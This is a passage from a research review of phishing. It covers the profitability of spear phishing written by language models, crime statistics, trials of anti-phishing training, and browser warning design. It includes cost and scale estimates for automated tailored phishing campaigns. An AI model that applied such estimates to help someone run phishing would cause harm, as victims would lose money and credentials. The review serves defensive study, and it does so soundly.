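The click rates, about 54% for both the model and the human experts, come from the researchers' own trial. The value per victim, $136, is an industry estimate. The researchers found no credible figures for how often a click on a lure leads to a payout, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6% (real estate), 2.35% (the median) and 7.9% (food and drink). They assumed that each email takes the model one minute and the expert 30 minutes.

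With the highest conversion rate and a wage of $2.25, the hourly profit is $342 using the model and $9.40 using the expert, or about 36 times as much with the model. The figure of 50 seems to come from the 2024 version, in which Heiding and colleagues used a Russian wage of $5.47. With that wage, the profits were $338.60 and $6.10, a ratio of 56.

Changing the other assumptions shows how unstable the ratio is:

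| Change to the 2026 version | Model, per hour | Expert, per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $342 | $9.40 | 36 |
| Victims are worth $68 instead of $136 | $168 | $3.60 | 47 |
| Conversion rate is 2.35% instead of 7.9% | $98 | $1.20 | 82 |
| Expert takes 7 minutes, as in Braunschweig | $342 | $48 | 7 |
| Expert takes 7 minutes, and click rates are also from Braunschweig | $62 | $20 | 3 |
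| Expert's 30 minutes cover all 24 recipients | $342 | $277 | 1.2 |

The ratio rises as phishing becomes less lucrative, because the expert's profit approaches zero. At the lowest conversion rate the expert loses money, so there is no ratio.

Working time matters most. The model includes 30 minutes of expert work for each recipient, but all 24 people in the expert group received the same email. If that half-hour is counted only once for the whole group, the advantage of automation almost disappears. Heiding and colleagues reasonably object that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group. When they researched and wrote individual emails by hand for four people, they took about 34 minutes per person. But they didn't send those emails to participants, so the model combines the click rate of a shared email with the working time of an individual one.

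The ratio depends just as much on the assumption that each email takes one minute with the model. A fully automated program needs hardly any human time. At six seconds per email, the ratio would exceed 360, although the criminal would earn only slightly more from each target. Profit per target is a steadier measure. Under the original assumptions, it is $5.69 for the model and $4.69 for the expert.

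The hourly figures exclude the cost of development, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. They calculate that a criminal must target 2,832 people to recover it at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest. With the Braunschweig click rate, the first two figures rise to about 15,700 and 66,000, and at the lowest conversion rate every email loses money. A criminal who copies or rents a finished tool would avoid most of the development cost.

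They also conclude that the model beats the expert for groups of around 5,000, whatever the conversion rate. With the inputs in the 2026 version, it does so only for groups larger than about 16,000.

Whether automated phishing is profitable therefore depends mainly on the conversion rate and the value per victim, which are the least certain inputs. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high.

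### Do crime figures show the effect?

In the comments on *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the trial, a reader was puzzled that they hadn't heard of scammers fully exploiting the method. The reply was that it was "just a matter of time". The best official figures cover 2025, so they can't show what criminals do with the models of late 2026.

**Recorded use of AI.** The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first in the series to count complaints related to AI. It counted 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of those losses. Only 803 of the AI-related complaints were about phishing or spoofing (faking a sender's identity), with losses of $10.3 million.

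The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It misses victims who didn't know a model wrote the message, and it could include someone who lost money on a fake AI company. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses (over $8 billion) shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap would also exist if most of those scams used no AI.

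Verizon (2026), a telecoms company that also sells security services, reports that the median attacker had researched or used generative AI for 15 distinct techniques. Those uses included phishing and research on targets, according to Underhill (2026) in *2026 Verizon DBIR*. This is evidence that attackers are interested in AI and use it, but not that their attacks succeed. AI companies' threat reports are also limited, because a company can observe misuse only on its own services. For example, no AI company could have seen the Braunschweig program write its emails, because it ran on the researchers' own computers.

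**Recorded losses.** Tailored lures should show up most clearly in phishing and in business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a company's executive or supplier, or take over a real account, to redirect payments. The FBI gives these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing, complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing and spoofing, losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
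| Business email compromise, complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise, losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |

Phishing losses grew more than elevenfold in two years while complaints fell by 36%, as might happen if lures were becoming fewer but better. But losses from business email compromise, where a convincing personal message matters most, rose by only 3%, even though losses from all internet crime rose by about two-thirds.

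The phishing figures may also reflect changes in reporting. Complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 between 2023 and 2025, even as the total fell. Criminals are unlikely to have changed their targets that quickly, so different people may have started reporting, or more of them may have given their age. A few large cases can also change the losses reported in a small category, such as malicious software, where they rose fourteenfold in 2025 alone, to $19.4 million.

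Many victims never report the crime. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates that actual losses in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, were over seven times the reported amount. The AI figure is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up and not separate evidence about AI.

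The FBI data suggest that a single value of $136 per victim is too simple. The average loss was about $1,100 per phishing complaint and $123,000 per complaint of business email compromise. People who lose a lot are more likely to complain, so these averages shouldn't be used in the profit model. But if a few victims account for most of the money, the lures' click rate matters less than whether they reach those victims.

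Neither the FBI nor Verizon compares losses from tailored lures with losses from generic ones, so their figures can't show that tailoring caused any of the increase. Data on breaches in general doesn't clearly point to better lures either. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. AI may have contributed to that change by speeding up attacks on software, but those attacks don't need a lure.

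Security vendors' figures can make the link look stronger than it is. Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda Networks, which attributes 66% of breaches to the 0.1% of phishing emails that are spear phishing. If another 31% of breaches start with software flaws, only 3% are left for all other causes. The two companies count different breaches, so their figures don't strictly contradict each other, but Barracuda's is at best a reason to investigate.

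Tailoring could be having an effect even though none is visible in the data. If criminals switched a tenth of their phishing emails from generic to tailored, and each tailored email drew 1.8 times as many clicks as a generic one, total clicks would rise by 8%. The FBI's count of phishing complaints fell by 35% between 2023 and 2024, so an 8% change could easily go unnoticed. To detect it, investigators would have to record whether each lure contained facts about its victim and how many similar lures failed.

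## Does training help people resist?

Embedded training means showing people advice on spotting lures as soon as they fall for a simulated one, for example by clicking a link in a test email. Many organisations use it alongside a yearly online course. Early trials showed large benefits, but in the biggest trials since then the effects have ranged from a small benefit to apparent harm.

### The early trials

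Embedded training rests on the idea that people learn well just after making a mistake. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a training system on this idea with his colleagues and described it in *PhishGuru* (Kumaraguru, 2009). In one of their first laboratory tests, three groups of 14 volunteers sorted email in a role-playing exercise, according to the software magazine Dr. Dobb's. Volunteers who saw the training after falling for a lure later made better decisions than those who received ordinary security notices.

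The team then tested the system on employees of a Portuguese company (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008, *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*). The share who clicked and gave information fell from 41% before training to 13% a week afterwards.

The strongest early evidence comes from a trial at Carnegie Mellon in late 2008. The researchers randomly divided 515 students and staff into three groups and sent everyone seven simulated lures and three genuine emails over 28 days. The lures appeared to come from university offices and offered things like extra internet bandwidth or a password renewal. In the two trained groups, people who clicked on the first day saw a short comic strip about phishing. One of these groups received a second training email two weeks later. People in the control group who clicked reached a fake login page and, if they filled it in, saw a thank-you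 message, so they never learned of their mistake.

| Group | Clicked on day 0 | Clicked on day 2 | Clicked on day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52.3% | 51.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained once | 51.7% | 35.5% | 23.8% |
| Trained twice | 45.0% | 31.6% | 25.6% |

At 28 days, the click rate in the two trained groups combined was 19 percentage points below the control group's, a relative reduction of 44%. The trial ended then, so it doesn't show how much longer the effect lasted.

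This trial is unusually informative because it included genuine emails. Trained people clicked on them about as often as everyone else, which suggests that training helped them tell lures from genuine email rather than just making them suspicious of all email. However, the groups were small, so the trial could have missed a drop of up to 20 percentage points in clicks on genuine email.

In *Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft”* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009), two training messages worked better than one only among people who had clicked on both training days. The overall rates on day 28 don't show this advantage, although the paper concludes that two messages are better than one.

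Something other than training may also explain some of the gap between trained and untrained people. About half of each group didn't click on day 0, and in the group trained once, those people never saw the comic strip. Yet the published percentages imply that only 17 of these 83 people (20%) clicked on day 28, compared with 27 of their 82 counterparts (33%) in the control group. This difference could be due to chance. But if the groups differed in some way from the start, the 19-point gap overstates the effect of training.

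The participants were also volunteers who had answered an email about protecting the university from identity theft. Only 2.4% of those who received it signed up. People who care about the subject may read training material more carefully than their colleagues. Cranor and two other faculty members later co-founded a company to commercialise the system.

### Three large trials

For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company chose them at random and sent each one eight simulated lures. Half were assigned to embedded training, so if they entered a password or enabled a malicious attachment, they landed on a page with an explanation, tips, a video and quizzes. Reading it was voluntary. The other half were not shown this page.

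The group assigned to training did worse than the untrained group. It clicked 3,593 times, or on about 6.1% of emails, compared with 3,087 times, or 5.2%, for the untrained group. That is 16% more clicks. The group assigned to training also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 invited employees completed the questionnaire, so the explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

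The published totals also make it unclear how much of the increase came from training. The trained group made 506 more clicks but had only 154 more people who clicked at least twice. The two groups together made only 503 third or later clicks. Unless trained staff made at least 85% of those, more people in the trained group must have clicked at least once, and their first click came before they could have seen any training. The trial is good evidence that this kind of page didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

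*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Staff received one simulated lure a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group, which saw an error page after clicking, or to one of four groups that saw embedded training instead. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and covered either phishing in general or the specific email the person had clicked on.

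Averaged over the ten lures, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. Training reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, or one click fewer for every 58 emails. After adjusting for the lure, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The difference is small, though chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

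The researchers also looked at a yearly training course that all staff had to take. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked on lures about as often as those who had last finished it more than a year earlier. Everyone had taken the course at some point, so this comparison can't show how often people would click without it. But if the course worked and its effect faded, those who had finished it recently should have clicked less often.

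Rozema and Davis tested the effect of training employees before they received lures. Of the 12,511 employees, about half watched lectures and took a quiz, and almost all the others did the same and then practised on sample emails. Only 462 had no training beforehand, because the firm had to train nearly everyone to meet its legal obligations. Each employee then received one lure within three months. The click rate was 10.5% for trained employees and 9.8% for the untrained control group.

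This result doesn't rule out a small benefit from training. Because the control group was so small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about two points fewer clicks among trained staff to 3.5 points more. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit from the hospital trial, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The claim in the paper's title, that training "(Still) Does Not Work", is stronger than the data support.

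| Trial | Time between lures | Clicks, untrained | Clicks, trained | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, day 28 | 2–7 days | 44.2% | 24.8% | −19.4 points | −44% |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | About 2 months | 5.2% | 6.1% | +0.9 points | +16% |
| Ho and colleagues | About 1 month | 13.8% | 12.0% | −1.7 points | −12% |
| Rozema and Davis | One lure only | 9.8% | 10.5% | +0.7 points | +7% |

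### The lure matters more than the training

In the hospital trial, a message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy drew 30.8%. That difference of 29 percentage points is about 17 times the benefit of training. At the firm that Rozema and Davis studied, lures rated hard on the NIST Phish Scale had a click rate eight percentage points higher than those rated easy, while trained and untrained staff differed by less than one point.

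For this reason, a falling click rate is poor evidence that a training programme works. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year and reported that continuous training halved successful attacks within six months. As with the Pistachio study, a fall over time is weak evidence that the training worked unless untrained colleagues received the same lures at the same time.

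It isn't clear whether training helps more with easy lures or hard ones. In Rozema and Davis's data, training seemed to raise clicks on easy lures and reduce them on hard ones, with a gap of nine to ten points between the two effects. They treat this result as marginal, and it depends on a control group of 462 people divided between three levels of difficulty. The hospital trial shows no such pattern. Training made no clear difference to the vacation-policy lure, which fooled about 31% of the control group and 30–32% of the trained groups, but it reduced clicks on an equally tempting message about a dress code from 30% to 27%.

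### Few people read the training

Training can only help people who look at it, and Ho and colleagues found that the training page stayed open for less than ten seconds in more than half of sessions. Depending on the type of training, 37–51% of sessions had no measurable duration, though software that blocks scripts may account for some of those. Staff completed only 24% of sessions. People seeing the training for the first time completed it no more often than those who had seen it before, so fatigue with the exercise doesn't seem to explain the low rate.

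Only staff who clicked on a lure were sent to training, so most saw none in any given month. Many who avoided the first lure clicked on a later one, and the share who had clicked at least once rose from under 10% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. The 1.7-point benefit is therefore an average that includes many people who had not yet seen any training, and the effect on those who read it could be larger.

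People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than people who were assigned the exercise but didn't finish it. People who finish voluntary training may be more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who finished a static page should then have done better too. Instead, each additional static session that someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

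That reply has some force, but people had to answer every question to complete the interactive exercise, while they only had to scroll down and press a button to complete the static page. Those who completed the exercise may therefore have already been more conscientious. The finding about repeated static sessions has a similar problem, since only people who keep clicking on lures get the chance to complete several.

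Comparing everyone assigned to each format avoids this selection bias. Averaged over the ten lures, click rates were 11.9% and 12.1% in the interactive groups and 12.2% and 12.0% in the static ones, so the format made almost no difference. But so few people completed the interactive exercise that even a real 19% benefit for them would barely change the group's average. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to finish the exercise.

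### Is it the lesson or the reminder?

If people hardly read the training material, training may help because it reminds them that phishing exists. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation. They sent three simulated lures over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and varied what happened after someone entered a password. Some people went straight to a training page. Others received an email the next morning warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group never found out that they had failed.

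| After a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Link to training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Deterrent email, no training page | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page and deterrent email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The deterrent email worked at least as well as the training page, although it contained no advice on recognising lures. Adding the page to the email made no significant difference. Most of the page's advantage over doing nothing comes from the last column, where about ten people in the control group failed all three tests, compared with one in the training group. These numbers are small, but the pattern fits the researchers' later interviews with 25 employees, nearly all of whom had ignored the page's content, often because they were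 busy. One closed the page on seeing the picture of a fish. Another had fallen for all three lures but could recite the rules for spotting them.

Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training comes from the periodic reminder, and that people fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge. Their experiment can't fully separate the effect of a reminder from that of a threat, because the deterrent email also went to the employee's manager. A reminder with no consequences would have been a better test.

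The study also tested two ways to make training more effective. People in the deterrent groups who failed twice had to complete a course, and they did no better afterwards than similar people who didn't take it. However, only about 20 people in the group used for this comparison had failed twice, too few to reveal a moderate benefit. Offering a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a lure changed neither reporting nor failure rates. Several employees thought it odd to be rewarded for doing their job.

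The reminder theory could explain why the trials' results differ, since a reminder should wear off. At Carnegie Mellon, lures arrived every few days and the effect was large. In the 2024 study, they came a few weeks apart and repeat failures fell. In the hospital trial, they came monthly and the benefit was small. In the 15-month trial, they came about every two months and there was no benefit. But the trials also differ in participants, training and lures, and nobody has randomly varied the time between lures in a trial of this size.

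The knowledge people gain from training also fades. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which security quiz scores rose after training but returned to their starting level within four or five months, and one in which the gain was gone after a month. According to Lain and colleagues, large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are inconclusive about whether gains in knowledge protect people.

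### Reporting

Training might still be worthwhile if it led more people to report lures, even if just as many clicked, but the direct evidence that it does is weak. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.7% of trained staff reported the lure, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training also did not clearly speed up the first report. Among the 17 lures that were both reported and clicked, the first report came before the first click 67% of the time in the control group, 75% after lectures alone and 29% after lectures with exercises, but that is too few lures to conclude much from these percentages.

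Making it easy to report suspicious emails, and replying to people who do, seem to matter more. In the 15-month trial, the company added a reporting button to its email program, and staff kept using it at a steady rate. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a lure were sent to 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably with one report in the first five minutes. People who were told that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because everyone who was told this had already recognised at least one malicious email, while the comparison group included people who had only reported genuine ones.

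Reporting a lure protects colleagues only if the security team can find the related emails sent to them. That is simple when everyone gets the same text. If a language model has written a different email for each person, the team has to search for something the emails share, such as a sender, a domain or a link. Rozema and Davis say it is unclear how useful early reports are against spear phishing.

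### Does training carry over to tailored lures?

None of these trials used lures that a language model had tailored to individuals. The lures in both of Lain and colleagues' studies imitated campaigns against the whole company, and the hospital used a vendor's templates. Kumaraguru calls the Carnegie Mellon emails spear phishing, but they targeted the whole university and contained nothing about the recipient.

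The Portuguese trial came closest to addressing the question by giving some employees training specifically about spear phishing. They were no better at identifying spear-phishing emails than colleagues who had received general training. Kumaraguru warns that few people fell for the later test emails and that employees had discussed the study among themselves, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

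Whether training carries over to personalised lures may depend on why it works. If it teaches people to look for clumsy wording and generic greetings, it should help less against a fluent email that uses the recipient's name and project. If it mainly reminds them to be alert, it could help with any lure, because an alert person might pause over a workshop invitation too. After pausing, though, Joan would still have to find something wrong with the email or confirm it some other way, and a tailored lure has fewer flaws for her to find.

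After earlier exercises and new training material, staff in the Braunschweig experiment clicked on 3.9% of generic emails, down from 6.0% in 2024, but on 10.4% of emails tailored by a model. At first glance, this suggests that training protects people only from generic lures.

Much of the apparent fall arises because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information about them, who click less. With a representative mix of staff, the click rate would have been about 5%. The remaining drop of about one percentage point could come from training, the warning that an exercise was coming, or a different choice of lures.

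Braunschweig also has no earlier figure for tailored emails. The 10.4% rate could be the same as it would have been for untrained staff, or training could have brought it down from 13%. The experiment had no randomly assigned untrained group, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. It shows that tailored lures still work on staff who have had some training, but not whether training makes the lures less effective.

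A proper test would randomly train half of a workforce, then randomly send each person either a generic or a tailored lure. If training reduced clicks on both kinds by the same proportion, its benefit would have carried over to tailored lures. Detecting a relative reduction as small as the one at the hospital, from a starting click rate of 10.4%, would take more than 8,000 trained and 8,000 untrained people for the tailored lures alone. That is about twice the number of employees in the whole Braunschweig experiment.

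## Do warnings work, and how soon do people stop noticing them?

Training has to stay in someone's memory until a lure arrives, which may take months. A warning appears at the moment of the decision, but it helps only if the person takes notice of it. Designers have three main options:

- A passive indicator, such as a padlock icon, shows the state of a page without interrupting anyone.
- A banner adds a line of text above a message, for example to mark an email from outside the organisation. The reader can ignore it and carry on.
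- A blocking warning covers the page, and the person has to choose between leaving and going ahead.

### Phishing warnings that block the way

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, invited 60 people to a laboratory for what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop and threatened to cancel the order. A link in the email led to a fake login page. The researchers had set the browsers to treat that page as phishing, so most participants saw a warning before they could log in.

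| Warning | Participants | Clicked a link | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, pop-up box | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, blocking page | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Firefox, blocking message | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Users could only close the pop-up, which Egelman and colleagues class as passive. It took up to five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing closed it by accident. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once for this reason.

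The blocking warnings in Firefox and Internet Explorer had very different results. Participants used the browser they had at home, so Firefox users may have been more cautious to begin with. The Internet Explorer warning also looked much like that browser's warning for minor certificate problems. Half of the Internet Explorer users said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of Firefox users, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One participant said they saw such warnings daily.

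A blocking warning can also prompt people to check for themselves. Eleven Firefox users went back to look at the email or the web address. One noticed that the email contained nothing personal and decided to log in through the shop's main page instead. A tailored email would have passed that check. Four Internet Explorer users looked at similar clues and wrongly concluded that the site was genuine.

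Many participants were protected without understanding the attack. About a third of those who left the fake site thought their order would now be cancelled, because they still believed the email.

### Why real browsers gave better results than the laboratory

Researchers have studied certificate warnings more than phishing warnings. A certificate is a file that a browser uses to check a website's identity, and the browser shows a warning when the check fails. This can happen because someone is intercepting the connection or because the server is badly configured.

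In the laboratory, most people ignored certificate warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) showed the warnings to 100 people while they looked up information online. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that 90% of participants continued to their bank's website in Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2, and 55% did in Firefox 3. For a university library's website, where less was at stake, the figures were 100% in Internet Explorer 7, 95% in Firefox 2 and 60% in Firefox 3.

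Akhawe and Felt then looked at real browsing. They recorded what users of Chrome and Firefox did after 25.4 million warnings in 2013. These are the shares of warnings after which the user went ahead:

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Much of the apparent improvement over laboratory results comes from comparing different types of warning. The low rates are for phishing and malware warnings, while the laboratory studies mostly tested certificate warnings. Chrome's 70% rate for certificate warnings is no better than many laboratory results.

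Firefox's 33% is lower than the 55–60% that Sunshine and colleagues found with a similar warning. Mozilla had changed the wording in between, but the laboratory setting probably raised the earlier figures. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of a banking website, 53% of all participants went ahead despite a warning, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role did so.

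The field data have limits too. Only about 2% of the warnings concerned phishing, though that was nearly half a million warnings. The users had agreed to share data with the browser makers, and Akhawe and Felt think these users may be less cautious than average. Firefox's figure for certificate warnings comes from about 11,000 shown to people testing unreleased versions.

Phishing warnings depend on a list of known phishing sites. If a criminal sends someone a link to a new site that nobody has reported, the browser has no basis for blocking it.

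### What design can change

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) investigated why Chrome users ignored so many more certificate warnings than Firefox users. They showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, and the share who continued to the site fell from 67.9% with Chrome's own warning to 56.1%. They estimate that Firefox's design, including a final confirmation box that they didn't copy, explains between a third and a half of the gap.

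Some of the remaining gap may come from how often each browser repeated its warnings. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a faulty site, while Chrome warned on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. That person ignores one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although their behaviour is the same.

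Several plausible improvements made no useful difference, including a drawing of a policeman staring at the user and a required second click. Of those who made the first click, 98% also made the second.

Google then redesigned the warning. The new version had simpler text, a bright blue button for leaving, and a link for going ahead that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested the text and the layout separately:

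| Version | Went ahead |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 69.1% |
| New text, old layout | 67.9% |
| New text, new layout | 41.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the layout. The new text helped people understand the threat slightly better, but only 49% correctly answered a two-option question about it. The layout therefore steered people to safety without their understanding the danger. Such a layout could be useful against tailored lures, which are hard to recognise by reading, but only if the software can identify which links to block.

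The result is also a reason to be cautious about relying on better explanations, including any that a language model might write for individual emails. But certificates are unusually hard to explain, and specific information does sometimes seem to matter. Chrome's old warning named the specific error in its main text, and users continued past 57% of warnings about expired certificates and 82% of those about unknown issuers. Firefox described the error only in a later window, and the type of error made little difference there.

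### Habituation, tiredness and judgement

Someone who clicks past a warning may have stopped noticing it, may be tired, or may have decided that it is a false alarm.

Habituation is a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. According to the theory that most of this research uses, the brain stores a model of what it has seen and compares each new sight with that model. Attention drops automatically when the two match and returns when they don't. It also recovers after a break, because the stored model fades.

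Researchers sometimes call all of this "warning fatigue", but ordinary tiredness reduces attention to everything, including new warnings that a habituated person should notice.

People can notice a warning and still make a reasoned decision to ignore it. In a study of 120 people summarised in CybSafe's *Don't work. Can't work*, all the participants noticed a warning about a PDF file, but 81.7% downloaded the file anyway. Changing the warning's colour might not have stopped them, because they had already seen it, but fewer false alarms might have given them more reason to believe it.

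These explanations are hard to separate using reaction times. About half of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while those who left took longer. People also dismissed the most common type of error fastest. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue, but people who had correctly learned that this error was usually harmless would also decide quickly.

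### How many false alarms come with each true one

Suppose Joan receives 50 emails a day, or 10,000 in 200 working days. Of these, 4,000 come from outside the university, including all ten lures.

| Rule for showing a warning | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every email from outside | 10 | 3,990 | 399 |
| A filter that flags 90% of lures and 1% of genuine emails | 9 | 100 | 11 |
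| A filter that flags 90% of lures and 0.1% of genuine emails | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |

If *π* is the share of emails that are lures, and *H* and *F* are now the filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate, then:

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − *π*) × *F* ÷ (*π* × *H*)

When lures are rare, reducing *F* improves this ratio far more than raising *H* does. If the 1% filter caught 99% of lures instead of 90%, Joan would still see ten false alarms for each true one.

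If every outside email carried a banner, she would see 20 banners a day and one lure a month. The banner would be accurate, but it would appear on every real workshop invitation as well as the fake one, so it wouldn't help her tell them apart. Organisations might still find it useful against a lure that poses as a colleague, because an outside address would contradict that claim.

The same reasoning may explain part of the difference between the browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe false alarms in the phishing list as negligible, and most people obeyed those warnings. Certificate errors, by contrast, have many harmless causes. Felt's slides for *Improving SSL warnings* mention a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. But Chrome users also saw 43 times as many certificate warnings as phishing warnings, so habituation could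 have produced the same pattern.

### Watching attention fall

Brain scans can detect a loss of attention that people might not be able to report. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual areas fell sharply after the second showing of a warning and kept falling with further repetition. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

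Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?*, extended the test to five consecutive days. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, give a fuller account of the same experiment. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner for half an hour each day while a camera tracked their eyes. In each session they saw 40 warnings four times each and rated how serious each was. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared with a symbol or a red background, or they jiggled or grew in size.

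The researchers also showed new pictures of ordinary software every day, which helped them separate habituation from tiredness, because tiredness would have reduced attention to the new pictures too.

People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced that number by about 0.31 if the warning always looked the same, compared with 0.20 if its appearance changed. So changing the appearance slowed the decline by about a third but didn't stop it.

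Overnight, people regained an average of 0.37 fixations, roughly half of what they lost between the first and fourth showings in a day. The scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no clear recovery on the fifth. Recovery was no greater for warnings that changed than for those that stayed the same.

Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation is an automatic response rather than wilful carelessness. That fits the scans, but the experiment didn't ask anyone to obey a warning, and its 160 showings a day were far more than people see at work.

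### Three weeks of app permissions

The same team then tested behaviour at a more realistic pace. Every weekday for three weeks, they asked students to install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Students had to refuse any app whose list included one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording sound at any time. They had passed a quiz on these rules before starting.

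The 102 students who stayed for at least seven days saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, about a third of which contained a risky permission. One randomly chosen group saw warnings that always looked the same, while the other saw warnings whose appearance kept changing.

| Warning | Refused risky apps at the start | Refused risky apps after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance | 87% | 55% |
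| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two-thirds of the fall. A break of a day or more seemed to roughly double the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, though that estimate is borderline.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Students who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen, so they could reasonably have concluded that the rule didn't matter. They may also have grown bored with the task. But both groups had these experiences, so the 21-point difference between them is good evidence that attention played a part. Whether the advantage would last beyond three weeks is less clear, since by then the students had seen many of the variations.

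In real use, however, the effect of Chrome's redesigned warning changed little over several months. People continued past 38% of warnings after its release and 39% several months later. Felt and colleagues note that most users saw no more than one such warning a month. The two studies covered different warnings and different people, but together they suggest that how often people see a warning matters more than how much time passes. At five warnings a day, protection can weaken badly within three weeks, while at one a month it may last much longer.

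### Making people look at the important part

Warnings can win back attention by changing completely or by making people deal with the part that matters. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its contents. According to Vance and colleagues, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third of what it had been.

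Felt and colleagues report that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also found that small hurdles in installation dialogs improved people's decisions. One likely reason is that a hurdle keeps people on the warning for longer. This seems to conflict with what happened in Chrome, where almost everyone made the extra click. But about 15% of those who reached Firefox's final confirmation box, which contained more technical information, turned back. A hurdle may need to interrupt the habit of clicking, which another simple button doesn't do.

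Hurdles also have drawbacks. Some participants in the study by Sunshine and colleagues found Firefox's warning so complicated that they asked to switch browsers. If Joan had to complete an extra step for each of her 20 outside emails a day, she would probably look for a way to turn it off, and she might start completing it out of habit.

### Does habituation spread?

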